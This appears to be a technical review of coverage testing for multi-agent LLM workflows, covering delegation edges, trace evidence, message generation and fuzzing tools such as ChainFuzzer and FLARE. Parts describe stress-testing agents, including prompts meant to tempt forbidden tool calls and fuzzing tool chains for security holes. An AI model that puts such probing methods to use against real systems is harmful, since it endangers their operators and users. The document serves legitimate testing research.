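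Chen and colleagues also classified 783 workflow bugs from public reports and found that only about a quarter were visible in the graph's connections alone. On their 135 test workflows, APSIS found 50% of the bugs with structural rules only and 84% when it also used the information about behavior. For bugs that make a workflow stall or run forever, the share rose from 24% to 81%. Structural rules miss many of these because a step can have an incoming edge and still wait for an input that nothing supplies. These percentages cover only known bugs, so the proportion of real workflows with a broken delegation edge remains unknown.

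Dead ends matter less in workflows built on handoffs. In OpenAI's library, any agent can end a run by answering the user, so an agent with no outgoing edges may be fine. Unreachable agents are a bigger concern, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh's method can miss them because it follows edges from the entry agent and counts only the agents it reaches.

If a developer of the airline workflow accidentally deletes the edge from triage to the FAQ agent, the FAQ agent disappears from the graph together with its edge back to triage, which leaves two agents and two edges. A test suite that uses both remaining edges covers 100% of them, even though customers can no longer reach the FAQ agent. Comparing the new graph with the previous one would expose the mistake. APSIS typically takes less than a second per workflow and AgentFlow about 14 seconds per project, so a team could rebuild the graph after every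 change.

### Choices that change the number of edges

A coverage percentage depends on the total number of edges, and that total depends on how the extractor treats several doubtful cases.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh count both handoffs and agent-as-tool calls as delegation edges. If the airline workflow used agent-as-tool calls, it would need no edges back to triage, so it would have two edges instead of four. Two workflows that do much the same thing can therefore have different numbers of edges.

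The researchers' own evidence includes very few cases like the airline workflow's detour through triage, because that workflow is the only one of their ten with edges that lead back to an earlier agent. In the other nine, the number of delegation edges is one less than the number of reachable agents, so each agent except the entry agent has a single incoming edge.

In two of the ten workflows, some transfers are made by ordinary Python code, which ends one agent's run and starts another agent without a model's decision. The researchers re-encoded these transfers as handoff edges so that every agent would be reachable from one entry point. Where Python code coordinated several sub-agents, they added a coordinator to the graph to represent that code. Without these additions, the graph would have been missing parts of the workflows. But the new edges differ from the others because the original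 code makes the transfer whenever it reaches that line, whereas a model has to choose a handoff. A failed test on a re-encoded edge may therefore reveal a problem that the original program doesn't have. Reporting these edges separately would be clearer.

A large total can also hide delegation edges. The researchers combine agents, allowed tools, restricted tools and delegation edges into 403 obligations, the items that a test suite should exercise. Restricted agent-tool pairs make up 248 of these and delegation edges only 41, so a single percentage for all obligations would mostly reflect the restrictions. A pair is supposed to count as restricted only if the workflow explicitly forbids it, but the extractor seems to treat every pair that isn't allowed as restricted. In each of the ten workflows, the allowed and restricted pairs add up to every possible combination of agent and tool. The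 paper's abstract gives 48 delegation edges, but the detailed results give 41, and only 41 fits the total of 403.

The last choice is how to handle a transfer when it's unclear from the code whether it can happen. AgentFlow includes every transfer that the program's structure permits, even if no run would make it. This approach, called over-approximation, makes sense when looking for bugs because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed fault. Xavier and colleagues also treat every conditional edge as possible, and they haven't measured how many false alarms this causes.

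Over-approximation can make 100% coverage impossible. For example, a handoff might depend on a setting that is always off, so no test could use it. Longer delegation paths make this worse, because a path can be impossible even when each of its edges is possible. If one edge is open only to business-class passengers and the next only to economy passengers, no passenger can follow both.

Missing edges have the opposite effect and make coverage look better than it is. They can result from custom orchestration code that the extractor doesn't recognize, or from agents that the workflow creates at run time. An impossible edge appears in the report as untested, so a developer can investigate and exclude it, but a missed edge doesn't appear at all. An extractor used for coverage should therefore probably include doubtful edges.

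## What counts as having exercised a delegation path?

A tester can count the delegation edges in a workflow from an extracted graph. To report what share of them the tests used, the tester also needs a rule for when a run counts as using an edge. The rule must specify how much of a path a test has to follow, what the trace has to show, and whether a live model has to choose the delegation.

### Counting obligations

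Kahani and Bagherzadeh measure coverage only over the parts of the coordination graph that a conversation could reach. The set of reachable agents, `A_reach`, contains the entry agent and every agent that a chain of delegation edges connects to it. From the delegation edges, `E_del`, they keep those between reachable agents:

`D = {(a, b) ∈ E_del : a ∈ A_reach and b ∈ A_reach}`

They likewise keep an agent-tool pair only if its agent is reachable. All three agents in the airline workflow are reachable, so every element of its graph becomes an obligation:

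| Kind of obligation | Items | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable agents | triage, FAQ, seat-booking | 3 |
| Allowed tools | FAQ with `faq_lookup_tool`; seat-booking with `update_seat` | 2 |
| Restricted tools | triage with either tool; FAQ with `update_seat`; seat-booking with `faq_lookup_tool` | 4 |
| Delegation edges | triage to each specialist, and each specialist back to triage | 4 |
| Total | | 13 |

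Coverage is the share of obligations that at least one test witnessed. For a test suite `X` and a set of obligations `O`:

`Cov(X, O, W) = |{ω ∈ O : W(x, ω) for some x ∈ X}| / |O|`

`W(x, ω)` is true if the trace of test `x` contains the evidence that obligation `ω` requires. Agent coverage requires each reachable agent to appear in some trace. Allowed-tool coverage requires the agent in each allowed pair to call the tool, and delegation coverage requires each edge in `D` to appear. Restricted pairs require explicit evidence of a forbidden attempt or a refusal, because the absence of a call doesn't show that anything would have stopped it.

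The seat-change test from the airline example covers 4 of the 13 obligations: two agents, one allowed tool and one delegation edge.

If tests start at the entry agent, a suite that covers every delegation edge also covers every agent, since each of the other agents has an incoming edge. But a suite can cover every agent and still miss some edges. For example, one conversation about a seat and another about baggage would visit all three agents but use only the two edges that lead out of triage. Edge coverage also doesn't guarantee tool coverage, because an agent can receive a conversation and reply without calling a tool.

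When a workflow has no obligations of a given kind, the formula would divide by zero, so Kahani and Bagherzadeh set coverage to 100%. A single-agent workflow therefore has full delegation coverage before anyone runs a test, and so does a workflow with several agents if the extractor misses every edge. The percentage is much easier to interpret if the report also gives the number of edges it is based on.

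The formula also doesn't account for how often a delegation happens. An edge that a model took once in fifty attempts counts the same as one it takes every time, so observing an edge once is little evidence that the model takes it reliably.

### Edges and longer paths

Suppose a customer changes her seat, then asks how big her bag can be, then asks for a refund, which the FAQ agent can't help with. If every agent follows its instructions, the conversation goes from triage to seat-booking, back to triage, to FAQ, and back to triage. It uses all four edges, so delegation coverage is 100%.

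But the four edges can combine into six sequences of two, and this conversation contains only three of them:

| Two-edge sequence | When it could happen | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| triage → seat-booking → triage | a customer changes her seat, then asks about something else | Yes |
| seat-booking → triage → FAQ | the next request after a seat change is a general question | Yes |
| triage → FAQ → triage | a customer asks something the FAQ agent can't answer | Yes |
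| FAQ → triage → seat-booking | a customer asks which rows are exit rows, then asks to move to one | No |
| FAQ → triage → FAQ | triage sends the FAQ agent a question it has just handed back | No |
| seat-booking → triage → seat-booking | triage treats a request that seat-booking handed back as a seat change | No |

The missing sequences are plausible. A customer could easily ask about exit rows before moving to one, and an endless loop between the FAQ and triage agents would start with FAQ → triage → FAQ.

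Returning to seat-booking would also expose a fault. The function attached to the edge from triage generates a flight number every time a model uses that edge, so a customer who goes back would get a new flight number mid-conversation. Any attached function that works correctly only if it runs once could cause similar problems. A test that enters seat-booking only once can't reveal this fault, even if the suite covers every edge.

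Ammann and Offutt's *Introduction to Software Testing* defines edge-pair coverage, which requires tests to follow every reachable path of up to two edges. For the airline workflow, tests must cover all six sequences. One conversation could do this in nine handoffs by going from triage to FAQ twice, then to seat-booking twice, then to FAQ again, returning to triage between visits. Several shorter conversations would be easier to produce.

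Tests can't cover every path here, because the graph has cycles. A customer can go from triage to a specialist and back any number of times, and each extra round makes a new path. Limiting the path length makes the number of paths finite, but that number still grows quickly as the limit rises. Starting from triage, there are 4 possible sequences of 4 handoffs, 32 of 10, and 1,024 of 20. OpenAI's turn limit doesn't limit the path length for the whole conversation, because it applies to one run and the customer can always send another message.

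Ammann and Offutt's alternative is prime-path coverage. A path is simple if it visits no agent twice, except that it may end where it started. A prime path is a simple path that isn't part of a longer simple path. Prime-path coverage requires tests to follow every prime path. The number of prime paths is finite, and covering them still makes tests go around each cycle. In one of their examples, a graph with seven nodes and nine edges has infinitely many paths but only nine prime paths.

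In the airline workflow, the prime paths are the same six sequences that edge-pair coverage requires. If a developer adds a direct edge from FAQ to seat-booking, the two criteria require different sequences. The workflow then has eight two-edge sequences and eight prime paths, but three of the prime paths have three edges, such as the one from seat-booking to triage, then to FAQ, and directly back to seat-booking. If no agent can delegate to itself, a suite that covers every prime path also covers every edge pair.

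Even prime-path coverage can overlook the fault introduced by this direct edge, a missing flight number. If a customer changed her seat earlier in the conversation, the flight number is already on record and the direct edge seems to work. A long test that starts with a seat change could therefore follow every prime path without exposing the fault.

Ammann and Offutt's data-flow criteria fit this case better. They require tests to follow a value from where a program stores it to where the program uses it. In the airline workflow, the edge from triage to seat-booking stores the flight number, and `update_seat` reads it. A developer who lists both places should notice that the path through FAQ can reach `update_seat` with no flight number stored.

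Many workflows don't need a separate requirement to cover longer paths. In the other nine workflows that Kahani and Bagherzadeh studied, only one path leads to each agent, so a test that starts at the entry agent can't use an edge without following the whole path to it. Covering every edge then also covers every path from the entry agent, but not if a test starts partway through the workflow.

Agent-as-tool calls complicate this, because control returns to the calling agent without another delegation edge. Suppose a coordinator can call a search agent and a writing agent. The graph has two edges but no two-edge path, so edge-pair coverage requires no more than edge coverage. Yet if the coordinator calls the writing agent first, the draft may be written without any search results. To catch this, a tester has to check the order of the calls as well as the paths in the graph.

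A live model may also take a longer route than the test intended. If a test targets seat-booking → triage → seat-booking, the run might go from triage to FAQ and back before it returns to seat-booking. Ammann and Offutt call this a sidetrip, because the run leaves the path at triage and rejoins it at triage. They recommend covering as many paths as possible without sidetrips, and allowing sidetrips only for those that remain. This seems sensible for handoffs too, because by default the seat-booking agent would also receive the exchange with FAQ, so its model would receive different input than on the direct path.

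### What the trace has to show

Delegation happens in stages, and a trace can show only some of them. If the FAQ agent's model outputs a call to the tool that transfers to the triage agent, it has attempted a delegation. The harness code still has to run any attached function, apply any filter to the conversation, and start the triage agent. If an error stops any of these steps, the delegation was attempted but not completed.

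An attempted delegation is enough to test the model's choice, but a test of whether the edge works should also check the trace to confirm that the receiving agent started. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a recorded handoff or agent-as-tool transfer as meeting their delegation criterion, even if the receiving agent does nothing useful.

OpenAI's library records a run as a series of spans, each covering one operation. According to OpenAI's *Tracing module*, a handoff span contains the names of the sending and receiving agents, but either name can be missing. A tester shouldn't count a span without a receiving agent as a completed handoff. An agent span lists the agent's tools and handoffs, which helps show what alternatives the model had.

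The handoff span doesn't include the conversation that the receiving agent got, so a filter that removes an essential tool result would leave the same span as one that changes nothing. Tests for the kind of damage that Sun and colleagues found, where a firm requirement turns into a caveat, therefore need more than a list of agents.

Some of this information is elsewhere in the trace. A generation span, which records a call to a model, stores the messages that the model received. A response span can hold the input in memory but exports only an identifier for the response. A team that depends on exported traces may therefore need its own code to save the input. Saving the conversation before and after the filter would also show what the filter removed.

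The trace should also record what comes back. When an agent is called as a tool, its result is a function output, which OpenAI's function span stores along with the input. A handoff back to the first agent is a separate edge with its own span. *Multi Agent*, in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, describes handoffs with separate filters for what an agent receives and what its work adds to the shared conversation. One built-in filter adds only the agent's last message. A test that checks only for the right two agents in the trace could miss a result that the filter dropped.

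Path coverage also needs the order of events. Edge coverage only checks whether each edge appears somewhere in a test's trace. If a tool reduces the trace to a set of edges, a tester can't tell whether a customer went to FAQ before or after seat-booking.

Splitting a conversation into several traces causes a similar problem. In the airline code that AgentOps reproduces, each user message starts a new trace, and a shared conversation identifier links the traces. In the example conversation, the handoff to seat-booking is in the trace of the first message. The handoffs from seat-booking to triage and from triage to FAQ are in a later trace, and the handoff from FAQ back to triage is in another. A tool that examines each trace separately would find all four edges but only one of the three covered two-edge sequences. To find the other two, it has to join the traces in order.

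### Elicited and forced traversal

Two tests can produce the same list of delegations for different reasons. In an elicited traversal, a live model receives a message and chooses to delegate. In a forced traversal, a script takes the model's place and outputs the delegation the tester wants.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh use elicited traversal. They run the agents on a real model but replace the tools with stubs that record each call without doing the work. If the trace shows a handoff from triage to FAQ, the model chose that edge at least once, given the message, instructions and descriptions it received. The test doesn't show whether the FAQ agent's real lookup tool works.

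The closest precedent for forced traversal is *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at BMW and Amazon Web Services. Their method replaces the LLM with a mock that returns prepared text or tool calls. The rest of the program runs as usual and records a trace, which the test checks for the expected tools and arguments.

The method also lets a test switch between the mock and a live model. In one example, an assistant for drivers helps a customer who needs winter tires. The mock handles the early part of the conversation, including calls that retrieve the vehicle's status and the customer's details. The test then switches to a live model and checks that the assistant looks for available appointments and books one.

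The published examples involve single agents with tools, but Kohl and colleagues propose testing interactions between agents in the same way. The method should carry over directly because a handoff is a tool call. To test the new direct edge in the airline workflow, a developer could prepare three responses: one in which the triage agent hands the conversation to FAQ, one in which the FAQ agent hands it to seat-booking, and one in which the seat-booking agent calls `update_seat`. With the real tool in place, the test would fail because the flight number is missing, without calling a live model.

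An elicited test with stubs would probably miss this fault, because the stub for `update_seat` never checks the flight number. If the FAQ agent's description is so vague that triage never chooses it, a forced test will still pass, because the scripted handoff reaches the FAQ agent anyway. Running a live model with real tools could catch both faults, but the tests would be slower and less predictable, and they would need a safe copy of the booking system.

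A forced traversal shows that the harness code can carry out a delegation, and an elicited traversal shows that a model has chosen to make it. A coverage report that combines them should mark which edges were only forced. Otherwise, a developer could script every handoff and report 100% delegation coverage for a workflow in which the live model never delegates.

High code coverage doesn't fill this gap, just as it didn't for the tests that Xiong and colleagues studied. Kohl and colleagues' tests for the driver assistant missed only one of 136 statements in the measured files, but that figure doesn't measure coverage of the live model's choices. The researchers also warn that an integration test gives little insight if mocks replace all the interacting components. They report benefits such as faster diagnosis of failures, but haven't measured these against a comparison group.

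Mixing scripted and live responses is useful for longer paths. To test whether the FAQ agent returns a refund request to triage, a developer could script the handoff from triage to FAQ and let a live model generate the FAQ agent's response. This would provide elicited evidence only for the second edge, from FAQ back to triage. The result would also depend on whether the scripted conversation is realistic, because the live model might act differently after a conversation produced by real agents.

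Scripting one side of an interaction predates language-model agents. *Ontology-based Test Generation for MultiAgent Systems* (Nguyen, Perini and Tonella, 2008) describes two earlier frameworks in which mock agents followed a set protocol to send messages to the agent under test. The tests then compared its replies with the expected behavior. By 2010, researchers had defined coverage criteria for interactions between agents. Some were based only on the protocol, while others also covered the plans that produced and handled the messages.

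Those plans were part of the program, so a tester could read them to see what would make an agent send a particular message. A language model's decision to delegate has no such plan. The tester can use the agent's instructions and descriptions to guess which messages might trigger delegation, but has to try those messages to find out.

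## How do you write an input that makes an agent delegate along a chosen edge?

A message that tests a delegation edge must first reach the agent at the start of the edge, and that agent must then pass it on instead of dealing with it. A tester who wants the airline's FAQ agent to return a customer to triage might ask about in-flight meals. The triage agent should send the question to the FAQ agent, whose lookup tool has no answer about meals, so the FAQ agent should hand the customer back.

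A live model may do something else. If the FAQ agent invents a menu, the edge remains untested and the tester needs another message. Kahani and Bagherzadeh automated this cycle of writing a message, running it and rewriting it. In their method, ordinary code works out what each test has to show, a language model writes the message, and the trace determines whether the message worked.

### From an obligation to a message

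The generator starts from the obligations in the coordination graph and turns each one into an objective, which is a request for one specific kind of evidence. There are four types:

| Objective | Evidence required in the trace |
|---|---|
| `Reach(a)` | agent *a* runs |
| `UseTool(a, t)` | agent *a* calls the allowed tool *t* |
| `RestrictTool(a, t)` | an attempt by agent *a* to use the forbidden tool *t*, or a refusal |
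| `Delegate(a, b)` | agent *a* delegates to agent *b* |

This step doesn't use a language model, so the same graph always produces the same objectives.

The generator then bundles objectives that a single test can meet. Each bundle has one main objective, the driver, and may include others that follow from it. For example, the FAQ agent can't call its lookup tool without running, so `Reach(FAQ)` can join the objective for that tool call. In the current version, only `Reach` objectives can join a driver of another type. The 13 airline objectives would therefore become ten tests.

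This rule is cautious, because when a test starts at triage and the FAQ agent calls its tool, the run has already used the edge from triage to FAQ, but the generator still writes a separate test for that edge. Kahani and Bagherzadeh keep tool calls and delegations apart because they need different kinds of message. Separate tests also make it easier to see which obligation a failed test was meant to cover. However, they cost more to run, and the researchers suggest merging more of them in larger workflows.

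The generator writes the messages with DSPy, a framework in which a developer specifies the inputs and outputs of a model call, together called a signature, instead of writing the whole prompt by hand. Each type of objective has its own signature because the messages need different and sometimes opposite properties. A `UseTool` message should require something the agent is allowed to do, while a `RestrictTool` message should tempt it to do something forbidden. A `Delegate` message should suit the first agent but require the second.

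In the researchers' published example, the `Delegate` signature receives a description of each of the two agents and a trigger, a short note about when the delegation should happen. For a handoff to a Spanish-language assistant, the trigger is "user prefers Spanish". But in the published specification of the airline workflow, all four edges have the trigger "delegate", which gives the generator no information about what a customer should ask.

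The resulting messages are ordinary requests. To reach the seat-booking agent, the generator wrote a request for a seat change. For the triage agent, it combined a flight change with a question about baggage. To make a social media agent search the web, it wrote a request for recent viral posts.

Each test consists of one message, so the customer can't answer a follow-up question. If the seat-booking agent asks for a confirmation number, the run ends before the agent calls `update_seat`, so a message meant to trigger that call should include the number. If the test starts at triage, a message meant to test the edge from seat-booking back to triage has to cause the handoff to seat-booking and the handoff back in one run. A request for a seat change plus a baggage question might do that.

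### Running and scoring each message

A message can be well written and still go to the wrong agent, or get an answer from an agent that should have delegated. The generator therefore runs each candidate message and gives it a score of 0 or 1:

`r(z) = 1` if message `z` contains no forbidden name and `W(z, ω)` is true for every objective `ω` in the bundle; otherwise `r(z) = 0`

As before, `W(z, ω)` is true if the trace contains the evidence that `ω` requires. Before running anything, the generator checks the message for forbidden names, such as the literal name of an agent or tool. A message that contains one scores zero and uses up an attempt.

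Without this check, the easiest way for the generator to test the edge from triage to FAQ would be to write "call `transfer_to_faq_agent`", since handoff functions in OpenAI's library have predictable names. A successful run would then show that the model can follow an order to call a named function, but customers don't know those names. The check is limited, though, because a message can still ask for "someone who handles bookings" without using the agent's name.

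If a message scores zero, the generator receives the verdict and the trace, then writes another message. It stops at the first success or after five attempts. If all five fail, it reports the objective as unrealized, so the developer knows which edges still have no test.

The score gives no partial credit. If an edge is two hops away, a message that completes only the first hop scores the same as one that never leaves the entry agent. The trace shows the generator how far the message got, but the generator has to work out which part to keep when it writes the next one.

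### Four attempts at a Spanish handoff

Kahani and Bagherzadeh publish one complete series of attempts, for the handoff from the general assistant to the Spanish-language assistant. The generator needed four messages:

| Attempt | What the message asked for | What the general assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | in Spanish, help with translating a paragraph into Spanish | replied in Spanish |
| 2 | in English, an explanation of a phrase in Spanish, and a transfer to a fluent speaker if the user's own Spanish wasn't perfect | replied in English |
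| 3 | in English, a brief explanation in Spanish, because the user was more comfortable in that language | replied in Spanish |
| 4 | in English, a brief summary, with either a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish | handed the user over |

The first and third messages probably failed because the general assistant could handle them itself. Its model can write Spanish, and handing off is optional. The third message even met the declared trigger, since the user said they were more comfortable in Spanish, but the assistant replied in Spanish without delegating. A request that fits the second agent's description may therefore not cause a delegation if the first agent can also handle it.

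The researchers attribute the fourth message's success to its explicit permission to connect the user with someone else. That seems right but incomplete, because the second message also mentioned a transfer. In the second message, the user asked for a transfer only if their Spanish wasn't good enough, and the assistant had little reason to think it wasn't. In the fourth, the user set no condition and presented a transfer as an acceptable alternative to a reply in Spanish.

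Chance may also have played a part, since the published trace shows only one run of each message. The request changed too, from translating a paragraph to explaining a phrase, then explaining a text, then summarizing a text. To find out whether the offer of a transfer made the difference, a tester could add it to the first message and run both versions several times.

In a coverage report, this edge looks the same as one that worked on the first attempt. But the failed messages may be more useful to the developer, because they suggest that Spanish speakers who don't ask for a transfer will often stay with the general assistant. If this is a problem, the developer should change the workflow. In the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's library, the tool description that the first agent's model receives includes any handoff description the developer writes for the receiving agent. The developer could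 state there that the Spanish assistant should take every user who writes in Spanish or prefers it.

The first and third messages would then make good tests of the new description. The generator's algorithm records each attempt with its trace and score but adds only successful messages to the test suite, so the developer would have to get the failed ones from the record.

### How many edges the generator reached

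Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried the generator on their ten workflows. They used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, both to write the messages and to run the agents, and they replaced the tools with stubs. They ran each evaluation once.

| Workflow | Agents | Delegation edges reached | Allowed-tool edges reached | Time (seconds) | Calls to the message-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `social_media_agent_system` | 2 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 311 | 33 |
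| `oai_customer_service` (the airline) | 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 290 | 47 |
| `oai_message_filter` (the Spanish handoff) | 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 138 | 27 |
| `deep_research_clone` | 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 161 | 23 |
| `value_investment` | 4 | 3 of 3 | 13 of 24 | 3,352 | 243 |
| `ydmitry_deep_research` | 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 498 | 59 |
| `oai_research_bot` | 4 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1,789 | 137 |
| `autopitch` | 7 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6,409 | 376 |
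| `oai_financial_research` | 7 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 7 | 7,353 | 407 |
| `octagon_vc_agents` | 12 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 12 | 18,915 | 2,285 |
| Total | 49 | 31 of 41 (75.6%) | 45 of 65 (69.2%) | 39,216 | 3,637 |

The paper's abstract and introduction report 36 of 48 delegation edges and 54 of 75 allowed-tool edges, but the count of 48 is doubtful. The researchers don't appear to have published a corrected version. The table's figures are more reliable because the results for the individual workflows add up to them, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh's later paper on mutation testing uses the same edge counts. The abstract's figures give success rates of 75% and 72%, which are close to the table's.

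Workflow size matters more. In the four workflows with two or three agents, the generator reached all nine delegation edges and all seven allowed-tool edges. In the other six, it reached 22 of 32 delegation edges (69%) and 38 of 58 allowed-tool edges (66%). Most of these workflows are demonstrations or research projects, and the researchers make no claim about the method's performance on much larger systems.

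They also compared looser and stricter instructions for the generator on the airline's two tool calls. Both versions succeeded with one model call per objective, so the task was too easy to show whether stricter instructions help.

A success in the table may also depend on the stubs. If the stub for `faq_lookup_tool` returns nothing useful, the FAQ agent could hand the customer back to triage even for a baggage question. The trace would then count as evidence for the edge, although the real tool would have supplied an answer and kept the customer with the FAQ agent. The paper doesn't specify what the stubs return in ordinary runs. For edges that depend on a tool's result, a tester should probably have the stub return realistic results, including the failure that is supposed to cause the delegation.

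Another limitation is that the same model writes the messages and runs the agents. The feedback loop keeps wording that worked on gpt-4.1-mini, and another model might respond differently to it. A team that changes its model should rerun its messages and may need to regenerate some.

The evaluation took almost 11 hours, nearly half of it on the workflow with 12 agents. Writing and revising the messages took 3,637 model calls, not counting those made by the agents under test. That is an average of about nine calls for each of the 403 obligations, which suggests that a single attempt often takes more than one call.

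The time and call totals also include tests that try to provoke forbidden tool calls. These tests probably account for most of both totals, because there are 248 of them and most used all their attempts without provoking the forbidden call. A developer who wants only delegation coverage could leave them out and would probably need much less time and far fewer calls, but the paper doesn't give separate totals.

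### Why some edges were missed

The paper names three main causes of the misses. Routes of two or more hops and specialists with overlapping roles explain most of the ten missed delegation edges, although the researchers don't give the cause of each miss. Handoff objects that the test harness couldn't call explain many of the missed tool calls.

On a longer route, the message has to make each agent delegate to the next one. Suppose the airline adds an upgrades agent that only the seat-booking agent can delegate to. A question about the price of business class might never reach the seat-booking agent, because triage could send it to the FAQ agent as a general question. A request for a plain seat change would reach the seat-booking agent but go no further, because that agent can handle it. The message has to look like a seat change to triage and like an upgrade to the seat-booking agent. One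 example is a request to move from seat 14C to business class and pay the difference.

The `Delegate` signature in the published example describes only the two agents on the edge. For the upgrades agent, it would describe seat-booking and upgrades but not triage, so the generator would have no information about the problem at triage until a trace failed. In `ydmitry_deep_research`, the generator missed three of the five allowed-tool edges, and the researchers attribute the misses to agents two hops from the entry agent.

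Even on a single hop, a message can reach the wrong agent when two agents have overlapping roles. If the airline had a special-requests agent alongside seat-booking, a request for an aisle seat because of a bad knee could reasonably go to either. In the three workflows that the paper describes as coordinators with several specialists (`oai_research_bot`, `oai_financial_research` and `octagon_vc_agents`), the generator reached 19 of 23 allowed-tool edges. It missed mainly when another specialist's role resembled the target's.

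A miss of this kind may also point to a fault in the workflow. If five messages written for one specialist all go to another, customers' requests may be misrouted too. If a model can't distinguish between two specialists, they may need clearer descriptions, or it may be better to merge them. OpenAI advises developers to split off another agent only when it needs different instructions, tools or policy.

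No message could have solved the problem with the handoff objects in `value_investment`, which the extractor had mistaken for ordinary tools. This workflow accounts for 11 of the 20 missed allowed-tool edges, and the researchers attribute many of the 11 to this mistake. Without `value_investment`, the generator would have reached 32 of 41 allowed-tool edges, or 78%. The generator reached all three of the workflow's delegation edges, so the mistake doesn't seem to have lowered the delegation figure.

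The `autopitch` result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't discuss the misses individually. The generator missed half of the delegation edges and a third of the allowed-tool edges. A developer with a similar result would have to read the traces to find out whether the messages stopped too early, went to the wrong specialist or ran into a harness error.

### Would it help to give the generator the route?

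Kahani and Bagherzadeh propose a generator that receives the explicit route to the target. This should be easy to build, because a standard search can find the route in the coordination graph. If the target were the upgrades agent, the generator would have descriptions of the triage, seat-booking and upgrades agents before it wrote the first message.

However, adding the route would probably help with at most four of the ten missed delegation edges, those in `autopitch` and `ydmitry_deep_research`. The other six are in the three workflows where a coordinator has several specialists. If the coordinator delegates directly to each specialist, as the paper's description suggests, the route to any of them is a single edge. The generator already has the descriptions of both agents on that edge, so the route would add no information.

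When roles overlap, giving the generator descriptions of the competing specialists would probably be more useful. Given descriptions of both a seat-booking agent and a special-requests agent, it could write a request that suits only one of them, such as a move from 14C to 15C with no mention of a medical need. The researchers suggest writing several quite different messages for the same obligation. This could also help, but it requires more runs, and the generator would still have to infer what distinguishes the specialists.

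Scripting the first handoff also avoids a long route, but the test no longer shows that a customer's message could get that far.

None of these changes has been tried on the missed edges, so there's no evidence yet of how many they would recover.

### Repairing a prompt from its trace

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for chains of tools. It looks for security holes that appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence, for example to search the web, download a file, save it and run it. To test such a chain, it needs a prompt that makes the agent call those tools in that order. This resembles delegation because a model again has to make a particular series of choices.

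A language model first writes a step-by-step request based on the chain and the descriptions of its tools. ChainFuzzer runs the agent with this request and records the model's reasoning, each tool call with its arguments and result, and any errors. A second model call compares this record with the intended chain and lists the reasons why the agent departed from it. The researchers describe five common kinds of reason, and similar problems could occur in the airline workflow:

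| Reason for the failure | What it might look like in the airline workflow |
|---|---|
| Something that a later step needs is missing | the customer asks for a seat change but gives no confirmation number |
| A step uses the wrong information, or only part of it | the seat-booking agent uses a seat number from earlier in the conversation |
| An argument has the wrong format | the customer asks for "a window seat" but the tool needs a seat number |
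| The agent waits for approval | the seat-booking agent asks the customer to confirm, which ends the run |
| The agent skips a step or chooses another tool | the triage agent answers the question itself |

Another model call then revises the prompt to address these reasons. It makes only local edits, such as adding a missing step or clarifying which file to use, and keeps as much as possible of what already works. ChainFuzzer repeats the cycle until the agent completes the whole chain five times in a row or the budget runs out.

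The researchers tested the system on 20 open-source agent applications. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, and ChainFuzzer itself used GPT-4o. It found prompts that met the five-in-a-row standard for 2,213 of 2,388 chains, or 93%. In a sample of 200 chains with ten runs each, the repairs made a large difference:

| Measure | First prompt | Repaired prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that completed the chain | 27.05% | 95.45% |
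| Chains completed five times in a row | 9.50% | 92.50% |

The first prompts did badly even though they listed the steps in order, which is another reason to doubt that the route alone would be enough for a delegation test. The comparison isn't exact, because a chain of tools can fail over a missing file or a wrong argument, and a handoff often doesn't need a file or an argument. Still, a generator given the route will probably also need a good diagnosis of each failed attempt.

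ChainFuzzer's 93% doesn't show that its method is better than Kahani and Bagherzadeh's, which reached 76% of delegation edges. Wu and colleagues tested ChainFuzzer on a newer model and required five successes in a row, while Kahani and Bagherzadeh required only one. The biggest difference is that ChainFuzzer's prompts can tell the agent which steps to take and in what order, while Kahani and Bagherzadeh's messages must cause a delegation without naming the target agent.

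For the airline workflow, such instructions might tell triage to send the customer to the FAQ agent first and then to seat-booking. A successful run would show that a live model can follow this route, which a scripted handoff doesn't show. But it would be weak evidence that an ordinary question about exit rows takes the same route.

The diagnosis and local edits could be useful even with the ban on names. If a message reaches the seat-booking agent but not the upgrades agent, the generator could keep the part about changing seats and revise only the part about paying for an upgrade. With small edits, the tester could also see which change caused the delegation. Neither paper tests this combination.

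## Can fuzzing reach delegation sequences without targeting them?

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's generator chooses an edge first and then looks for a message that leads along it. Fuzzing doesn't need a target. A fuzzer runs a program many times on automatically varied inputs and checks for crashes or other faults. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input runs. It keeps any input that reaches new code and varies it further, so later inputs can get deeper into the program step by step. For example, a random change might get an image file past the program's first format check, and another change might get it past the second, without anyone having to work out what either check requires.

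*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to multi-agent workflows built with AutoGen, in which agents take turns in a conversation. The developer either fixes the order of the turns or lets a model pick the next speaker. When the order is fixed, the program passes the turn on, so a completed sequence is no evidence that a model would choose to delegate.

### From source code to legal sequences

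Before FLARE runs a workflow, two language-model agents read the workflow's source code and notes on how AutoGen works. One writes a specification in four parts: how the workflow's agents depend on each other, how a run should end, what each agent's task is, and how the agents use their tools. FLARE later compares the runs with this specification to find failures.

The other agent writes the two lists that FLARE uses to measure coverage. One contains the actions each agent might take, and the other contains the legal sequences, which are the orders in which the agents may act over a full run.

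ShortsMaker, a workflow that makes short videos, shows how this works. A script writer produces a text, a voice actor and a graphic designer work from it, and a director combines the results and ends the run. In fixed order, there is one legal sequence:

`script writer → voice actor → graphic designer → director → end`

In free order there are two possible sequences, because the voice actor and the graphic designer don't need each other's work and can swap places. Four agents can be ordered in 24 ways, so the model has to infer from their tasks that only two of these orders make sense. But ordinary code can compute the sequences that edge-pair or prime-path coverage requires, because those depend only on the graph.

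### What FLARE varies

FLARE starts from a pool of seeds. Each seed combines a task for the workflow, the model settings of its agents, and a starting order for the agents. Another language model writes the tasks from the application's documentation, and one further seed has an empty input. All seeds begin with the same weight, the default settings and the default order. FLARE then repeats these steps until its time runs out:

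1. Pick a seed at random, with a better chance for seeds that have a higher weight.
2. Pick one agent at random and change its temperature (how random the model's output is), its model family, both or neither.
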